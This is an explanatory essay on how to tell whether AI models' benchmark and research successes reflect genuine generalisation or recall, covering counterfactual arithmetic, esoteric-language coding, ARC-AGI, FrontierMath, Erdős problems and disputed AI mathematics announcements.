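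Addition in base 9 uses the same procedure as ordinary addition except that carrying starts at nine, so it tests whether someone understands the procedure or has only memorised sums. Base 9 is a better test than base 8 or base 16 because programmers use and write about those bases, which makes a model more likely to have seen sums in them.

*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) notes that the study covered 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2. The models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though mostly better than guessing. Wu and colleagues also asked each model a simple question about the new rule to check that it had understood the change. For base 9, such a question could be which number comes after 8 (the answer is 10). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the tasks.

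A high score under changed rules would show that the model isn't reciting answers or following a routine that works only under the usual rules. A lower score is harder to interpret. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, even though they understand both, because they have practised only base 10. The models did better than chance, so they had probably learned something general, along with habits that caused mistakes under the changed rules.

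These results are for models from 2023, which predate models that reason at length before answering. Unfamiliar programming languages provide a similar test for more recent models.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems in esoteric languages. People invent such languages as jokes or puzzles and hardly ever use them for real work. In Brainfuck, for example, a program works on a row of memory cells with eight one-character commands. Python adds two numbers with `a + b`. A Brainfuck program can add the number in one cell to the number in the next with

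`[->+<]`

This means: until the current cell is zero, subtract 1 from it, move right, add 1, and move back left.

The languages in the study can all express any program that Python can. The problems range from adding two numbers to standard algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six of its tests. The models received the language's documentation with every problem, and in some conditions they could also see error messages and try up to five times.

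For each language, the table gives the best score by any model under any condition and the number of public projects tagged with that language on the code-sharing site GitHub.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
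| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The baseline in Python and JavaScript is the strongest part of the study. It shows that the best models could work out the algorithms, so their failures in the esoteric languages must come from the languages themselves. No model solved any problem in those languages above the easiest of four levels. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

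The errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, for example by moving one cell too far. In Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, it often included visible characters, and the program failed before it started.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. Their own counts fit this poorly, since the models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer projects than Whitespace and less than a twentieth as many as Brainfuck. The design of the languages probably matters a great deal too. As Sharma and Chopra say, the inventors made these languages awkward on purpose, and most human programmers would also do far worse in Brainfuck than in Python. Separating the two causes would require a new language that is as convenient as Python but looks nothing like it.

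A high score in one of these languages would be hard to explain by copying, because there is so little code to copy. The low scores show that these models could not apply their programming ability to an awkward, unfamiliar notation when given documentation and a few examples. They don't show that the models' Python solutions come from memory, since someone who knows how to program might also fail to write the same algorithm in Whitespace.

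### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 as part of a proposal for measuring intelligence. Each task has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, so the corpus is an attempt to meet the new-problem standard. The following very simple task in this style uses digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

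| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 |
| | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| | 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| | 0 0 3 | 0 0 0 |
| | 0 0 0 | 4 0 3 |
| Test | 0 0 5 | ? |
| | 0 1 0 | ? |
| | 0 0 6 | ? |

Coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. In the test, the 5 should land on top of the 6, so the output is 0 0 0, then 0 0 5, then 0 1 6. Neither example shows one cell landing on another. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. They require only basic ideas about objects, shapes and space, so knowing many facts is no advantage.

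The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the benchmark, publishes some tasks for practice but calculates official scores on private ones. If developers could see the test tasks, they could train on them or build a solution to each by hand. The foundation keeps one private set for testing commercial models, whose owners could in principle record the tasks, and a more tightly guarded set for its competitions.

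In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as the first version but requires more reasoning steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second. The table shows how quickly scores rose.

| System | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
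| NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition | 2025 | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement system | 2025 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% |

The three scores in the middle come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). They are not strictly comparable, because the competition limited computing power, while Poetiq's system repeatedly revised its solutions at a cost of about $30 per task. The last score comes from a table in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

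A high score on private tasks rules out stored answers. If the tasks are as different from each other as the foundation intends, it also rules out a stored method for solving the particular task, but not extensive practice on similar tasks. A low score can have causes other than poor reasoning. For example, a language model may receive the grid as rows of numbers, while people see a picture.

### Whether models had learned the format

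The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had practised on tasks like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence comes from a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta" in its written reasoning. ARC tasks use this colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention colours or the benchmark's name.

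The foundation also describes how a company could have a model practise on a large scale. The model can invent new tasks, solve them and check the solutions automatically. The company then trains it on the reasoning that worked and repeats the process, possibly with millions of tasks. If these cover the range of possible rules densely enough, the private tasks are new examples of a kind the model has already practised.

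The colour code is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC data, but weak evidence of practice on this scale. The public tasks and many discussions of them are on the web, so a model could have learned the code without any special effort by Google. *ARC-AGI-3* also reports that models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. These models presumably had access to much the same web pages, so knowing the format was evidently not enough to do well.

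One possible reply is that people practise too, which is much like Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison with altitude training. Pupils work through old exam papers, and nobody dismisses their results because they knew what the questions would look like. This reply is convincing for practice that teaches only the format, such as learning that 3 means green, but less convincing for practice on millions of generated tasks. A pupil who had already met every kind of question that could come up might get full marks honestly, but her result would be weak evidence of how she would handle a new kind.

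The practice matters to ARC's designers because they want to measure how well a system handles the new kind of task, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the tasks solved. Knowing the amount and variety of practice would settle how to interpret the 95.0%, but outsiders don't have this information.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

The foundation responded to this problem with ARC-AGI-3, which is the first major change of format since 2019, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each task is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and the player has up to five keys, an undo key and the ability to select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things and seeing what happens, and then plan how to win.

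Twenty-five games are public, and 110 are private. In the earlier versions, the private tasks resembled the public ones. This time, the ARC Prize Foundation gave the private games different mechanics so that practice on the public ones would help less. It also avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that a model completes,

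level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure comes from a better-than-average player who had never seen the game. If that person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the level score is 25%, and if the model needs 50, it is 4%. The test stops a model that uses more than five times as many actions as a typical person. Later levels count for more, and extra credit for beating the human figure is limited. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved levels inefficiently or failed to solve them. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so a typical person would not necessarily complete them all.

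When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it keeps from earlier steps. The lower score comes from a standard harness, which the foundation uses for all companies' models so that it can compare them. The higher score comes from a harness with OpenAI's own context management features, which select what to keep as the record of earlier moves grows.

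The ARC Prize Foundation had already found that a harness can greatly change a model's score. It had researchers build harnesses around three public games and tested the harnesses on other public games that the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one of the three games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and control the game well enough to win, so its failure without the harness had some other cause. The second shows that a strategy people build into a harness may not transfer to another game.

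OpenAI's 99.9% is unlikely to come only from strategies for the public games, because the private games work differently. Both September results used the same model and test, so the 37-point gap must come from the harness. A player who forgets what a key did 50 moves earlier will waste actions, however well he reasons, and good notes would help him. If OpenAI developed its context management for long tasks in general, counting it as part of the system is reasonable, just as it would be reasonable to let a person take notes. If OpenAI tuned it on games of this type, the higher score partly measures the engineers' knowledge of the test.

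Even 62.7% is a very large improvement in six months, and the use of private games rules out memorised solutions about as well as any test of this kind can. But the concern about practice also applies here, because since March any company has been able to study the public games and generate thousands of similar ones. The foundation excludes systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 from its official ranking, but it can't inspect the training data of a general model.

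### Unpublished mathematics problems

FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses private test items in advanced mathematics. Mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark and know the answers, but Epoch has published almost none of the problems. A model therefore can't have found the answers on a forum, as was suspected in Sutskever's example.

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

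In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch reported that its update had addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so some of the early failures may have been due to errors in the benchmark. Such errors can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%, though.

A model's developer may have access to test problems even if they are unpublished. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, and Epoch has acknowledged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders have to take its word that it didn't. A model may also have learned the method for a new problem from a published paper.

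## Problems nobody had solved

If nobody has solved a problem, not even a model's developer can have had access to the answer. Solving such a problem meets the new-to-everyone standard and seems to rule out contamination without any search of the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom give this as a reason for testing models on open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

Solving an open problem is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. A problem that specialists consider open may already have a solution in a paper they have overlooked. If not, the literature may still contain a method that solves it with little change, and models can learn methods from documents that never state the answer. A person may also have given the model the decisive idea. Claims made since October 2025 have faced all of these difficulties.

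### Solutions that were already in the literature

Many of the claims concern problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these problems on a website in 2023. By August 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were still unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

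In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom objected at once. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, he explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself but had found existing papers that he had missed. This was still useful, because mathematicians often describe the same problem in different terms. Weil's post has since disappeared, and the OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted their mistake.

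A case from that December is harder to classify. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had GPT-5.2 write a proof for Erdős problem 333, and Barreto announced it on Christmas morning as probably the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. The model may have recalled that paper or worked out the answer afresh. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, but nobody could find an earlier solution to that one.

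A team led by Google DeepMind checked 700 problems marked as open on Bloom's site. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, reports that the team settled 13 of them. Five solutions seemed to be new, while the other eight were already in the literature. (Quanta Magazine gives the figures as four and nine.)

If a few problems on a list of open problems have already been solved, they can account for most of a model's successes. Suppose somebody has already solved 20 problems on a list of 1,000. A model that finds all 20 solutions and solves 1% of the other 980 problems will produce about 30 answers, two-thirds of which are not new. Even careful curators miss existing solutions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to drop a question about group theory because its answer was already in print.

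### New to mathematicians or new to the model

The 1977 paper shows that the solution to problem 333 was not new to mathematicians, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's training data contained that paper or another account of the solution. Judging whether mathematics has advanced requires comparing a solution with everything people have written, while judging whether a model has generalised requires comparing it with the model's training data. A problem's being open is only indirect evidence about what that data contains.

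The First Proof project uses problems that are new to the model but not to everyone. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes its second batch, ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without posting the solutions online. The organisers gave them to four AI systems. For seven of the ten, expert referees judged at least one system's solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. These successes do not meet the new-to-everyone standard, but a copied answer is about as unlikely an explanation for them as for a solution to an open problem. The problems also have the advantage of being known to be solvable.

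Even if a problem really was open, the training data may have contained almost all the ideas needed to solve it, and some problems are open mainly because few people have tried them. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark for this reason. Many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

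### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom therefore picked the unsolved problems he considered most difficult and interesting. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. He says himself that the choice is subjective. The resulting benchmark, which Epoch AI announced on 1 September 2026, has 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

The oldest problem is Erdős problem 1, from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

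A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no human help or internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra also disproved the conjecture in problem 1 during this run, but Epoch did not count the result because it cost $405 at the model's final prices. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, which brought the total to five.

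| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), so a report that mentioned only the five successes would make the model look more reliable than it is. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

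No solution to any of the 68 was known in August 2026, so the solutions are very unlikely to have been copied. The repeated attempts are some further evidence of this. Problem 126 asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* numbers. Astra's four proofs seem to contain three distinct arguments, which give lower bounds proportional to *n*^(1/8), *n*^(1/3) and *n*^(1/2). A model reproducing one memorised proof would presumably not vary this much.

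Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows how a solution can be new even though its methods are familiar. The conjecture is that a network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. For *k* = 3, the only tree is a chain of two links. Among 10 people with 6 friendships, for example, somebody must have at least two friends, because the friendships have 12 ends to share among 10 people.

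Astra's proof counts the ways to list the points in some order and then mark a point that is linked to the first one. In a network with *m* links, there are 2*m* · (*n* − 1)! ways. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the main step is an argument by induction, which shows that

2*m* · (*n* − 1)! ≤ *C* + (*k* − 2) · *n*!

Here *C* counts the cases in which the points up to the marked one contain a copy of the tree that starts at the first point. If the network doesn't contain the tree, *C* is 0, and dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. So any network with more links than this contains the tree.

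Induction and counting are in every textbook on the subject, so Astra's training data certainly contained them. Mathematicians also had both techniques throughout the 64 years in which nobody proved the conjecture. The proof meets the new-problem standard unless the literature contains a very similar argument about some other question, and specialists have had little time to check for one. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but describe their accounts of all five solutions as placeholders until experts have studied the solutions properly.

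These problems are becoming less useful for testing later models. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Epoch plans to compare later models only on problems still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

### How new the methods were

The most detailed published argument about novelty concerns a question in group theory. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians wanted to know whether all groups are sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate them in a particular way. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had found a group that isn't sofic, along with nine other results. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade.

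Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, then examined the proof as he would a person's. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that he and some colleagues traced the key step to a combination of ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI later corrected its statement about the lack of progress.

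Scientific American's view was that the model showed great patience in assembling existing pieces rather than making a profound intellectual leap. But specialists had had access to both papers for seven years, and as far as anyone knows, none had combined them this way. Neither paper contained the solution by itself, so the result is hard to dismiss as a close match to something in the training data. It is much weaker evidence that the model can come up with ideas nobody has published.

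A more serious complaint concerned another of the ten results, an improved estimate of how densely balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said that the proof relied on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented this argument as its own. He called this research misconduct. OpenAI said that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and would make small updates to the paper. For the question of generalisation, who deserves credit matters less than how much was left to do once the 2016 argument was available.

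Mathematicians rated an earlier OpenAI result, from May 2026, much more highly. It concerns the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946 and which asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts believed Erdős's conjectured limit, but an internal OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed it by using tools from algebraic number theory. The tools were well known, so even here the novelty lay in applying them to a distant subject, but nobody had successfully used them on this problem before. Tim Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to a leading journal, he would have "recommended acceptance without any hesitation".

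Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. They add that a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed may solve even a famous problem, and that experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work.

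### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. These figures don't give a success rate, because a group can contain several results or several proofs of the same one, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough.

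Tao complains that, in most public evidence about AI and mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not". Some projects do report how many problems they tried.

| Project | Problems tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system | 67 | Slightly improved the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36 |
| Google DeepMind's check of Bloom's website | 700 | Five apparently new solutions and eight from the literature |
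| Google DeepMind's search for Lean proofs | 353 | Nine |
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | 68 | Two |

The AlphaEvolve figures come from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The rows are not comparable, because the problems differ greatly in difficulty and slight improvements are not equivalent to full solutions. The 353 items in the third row include parts and variants of problems, and the nine successes come from only seven problems.

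One verified solution shows that a model can solve some open problem, but it is not enough to predict how the model would do on the next one. When a company tries a model on thousands of problems, the model will tend to solve those that were already closest to being solved in the literature, so its successes do not represent open problems in general. The failures would show the limits of the model's ability, but OpenAI has published only statistics about them.

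Not all of the October proofs are correct. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of an error with a plus or minus sign, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. It also revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Those proofs don't always cover everything in the manuscript. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the Lean code for one group of geometry results includes selected bounds but leaves out a set of related inequalities.

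A Lean check establishes that a proof is valid for the statement in the code, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians wanted proved (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean code did not match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. Lean also can't detect contamination, since it would accept a proof copied from a book as readily as a new one.

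Specialists have looked more closely at one of the October results, which concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. These zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros that matter for the primes have a real part of exactly 1/2. One manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8, and another makes the weaker claim for 11/12. Either would be a major advance. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, the mathematician Alexander Dunn said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 proof was correct. The proof draws on techniques Dunn had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł, so he could also recognise where some of it came from.

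A later result built on more extensive existing work. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists accepted the Lean proof on 10 November, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On that view, the problem stayed open mainly because the remaining work was so complicated, and the result is better evidence that the model can complete long, complicated work than that it can produce new ideas.

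### What people contributed

A person can also give a model the decisive idea while it is working on a problem. Epoch's tests exclude this because the models work alone, but company announcements often do not make clear whether it happened. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated that the company's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs but had not produced the mathematical arguments. Outsiders would need the full prompts and records to confirm this.

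The same question arose in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Reuters, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times, 2026). If so, Claude could have had crucial information about the enzymes from the researchers' messages, even if its training data contained nothing about them. A search of the training data would miss this.

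There is a similar dispute about Navier–Stokes. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, and that OpenAI denied it. The report is a Ukrainian site's summary of an article in The Conversation, so it is thin evidence for either side. Alpöge works for Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor.

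On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. According to Dagens PS's *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, the Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean have examined the proof and say they are fully confident that it is correct. Alpöge credits Claude with much of the decisive progress towards the end. This is strong testimony that the model contributed something important, but it leaves unclear how much of the route to the proof he had worked out by then.

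The announcement also shows how hard it can be to know that a problem is unsolved. Hours later, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had a 900-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months before and that they are still checking it. If his proof is correct, a few people may already have had a solution when Claude helped to find one.

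## What can be inferred about learning from each kind of success

A test score is evidence for an ability only to the extent that a model without the ability would have been unlikely to get it. Suppose a model scores 90% in a mathematics competition, and there are just two possible explanations: it works out solutions, or it recalls them. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the score on the odds between the two:

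odds after the score = odds before × *p*(score | works out) / *p*(score | recalls)

If the problems have been on the web for years, a model that works out its solutions and one that relies on recall might each have a 50% chance of a high score. The ratio of those probabilities is 1, so the score doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. If the problems are new, the model that relies on recall might have only a 1% chance. The ratio is then 50, and someone who started with even odds should now be 98% confident that the model works out its solutions. These probabilities are invented, and real scores have more than two possible explanations. Each of the four standards rules out different ones.

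### One score under four standards

Suppose the model solved 27 of the competition's 30 problems. Each row of the table shows what we could infer from this result if we knew the problems met that row's standard. The people who set a competition know the answers, so for the last row we have to imagine 30 open problems instead.

| Standard | What someone has established | What the 90% supports | What remains possible |
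|---|---|---|---|
| New-wording | The text of the problems is not in the training data | The model doesn't need the exact wording | It recalled solutions from reworded copies |
| New-sample | The problems are fresh draws from the same source as its practice problems | It will solve most further problems from that source | A close match supplied each method, and it would fail in a different competition |
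| New-problem | No close match in the training data supplies any of the solutions | It can find solutions for itself in this kind of mathematics | The search missed some matches, or the ability is limited to competition problems |
| New-to-everyone | Nobody knew a solution when the model started | It solved problems that mathematicians had not | Known methods needed little change, someone had overlooked a published solution, or a person supplied the idea |

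A result can therefore meet the new-to-everyone standard without meeting the new-problem standard. The score is also imprecise. For 30 problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 25 percentage points, so the model's true success rate on such problems could be as low as 65%.

If a search finds close matches for all 27 problems the model solved but for none of the three it failed, recall becomes a much more likely explanation for its success. This wouldn't prove recall, because problems that appear often on the web may also be easier. If the model does equally well on problems with and without close matches, the matches probably made little difference.

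### Skill bought with training data

The complaint that critics change the standard after every success long predates language models. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics said "that's not thinking". Chollet (2019) quotes her in *On the Measure of Intelligence* and sides with the critics.

Chollet argues that people who play chess well have shown intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess. Whatever enabled them to learn it would have enabled them to learn many other things. The same inference fails for machines because engineers can give a program skill without giving it this general ability. They can build their own knowledge into the program or supply so much training data that it hardly ever meets an unfamiliar situation. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good move for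 each of an enormous number of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, uses the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored moves it could play very well, but it would need a new set for the next game.

OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

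Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation:

- Local generalisation is handling new cases from a known source after training on many similar ones, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs.
- Broad generalisation is handling a wide category of tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. A household robot would show it by making coffee in a kitchen it had never entered.
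- Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet knew of no examples except people and possibly other animals.

Local generalisation corresponds roughly to the new-sample standard. Broad and extreme generalisation have no counterpart among the four standards, because they concern the range of tasks a system can handle, and even proving a famous conjecture is success at a single task.

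Chollet also wants test tasks to be new to the developers, not just to the system. Otherwise the developers can solve the tasks themselves and write the solution into the program, as some did in the 1960s with puzzles from human intelligence tests.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet's point about training data holds either way, but it is hard to apply because companies rarely disclose how much practice went into a score. He accepts that skill is the right measure when one only wants the task done.

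### Approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that language models succeed by "universal approximate retrieval" (*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, 2024). A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model reconstructs text word by word and mixes material from many sources. It can therefore produce an answer without reasoning, even when that answer appears nowhere in its training data.

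He tested this on planning problems about stacking blocks. His group replaced the names of the objects and actions, which doesn't affect the logic of a problem but makes it harder to match with familiar text. GPT-4's performance fell sharply, while ordinary planning programs solved the problems easily. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, repeated the comparison with newer models, including three reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The table lists four of the models and how many of 600 problems each solved.

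| Model | Usual names | Changed names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 376 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 582 | 256 |
| OpenAI o1-preview (reasoning model) | 587 | 317 |

Matching the problems with text about blocks is unlikely to explain how o1-preview solved 317 of them with the names changed. But changing only the names reduced the number it solved by 46%, so the model had not fully separated the logic from the words.

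Kambhampati and colleagues extended the retrieval account to cover these results. During training, a reasoning model proposes many solutions, a program checks them, and the model is updated to make the correct ones more likely. They described this as "compiling reasoning into retrieval", because a solution that once required repeated guessing and checking becomes a good first guess. They considered it still undecided whether the models had moved beyond retrieval.

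By July 2026, Kambhampati placed reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He compares their intermediate steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, when the words themselves hardly matter. His group had found that replacing correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace written steps. A model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how it found an answer, even if every step is valid.

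Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this picture. He told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance result reasons "like a human would", and that it is more productive to discuss what models can do. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has answered this kind of argument by saying that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust a system. Each view makes sense for a different use. Anyone can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, but someone who relies on a model's answers in a field where nobody can check them needs to know when its method will stop working.

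Kambhampati has made the retrieval account harder to test by extending it. In 2024, it implied that a model should perform much worse when the names in a problem were changed, which a test could have shown to be false. If "retrieval" now includes assembling a new proof from scattered techniques, it is hard to think of a success that would count against the account.

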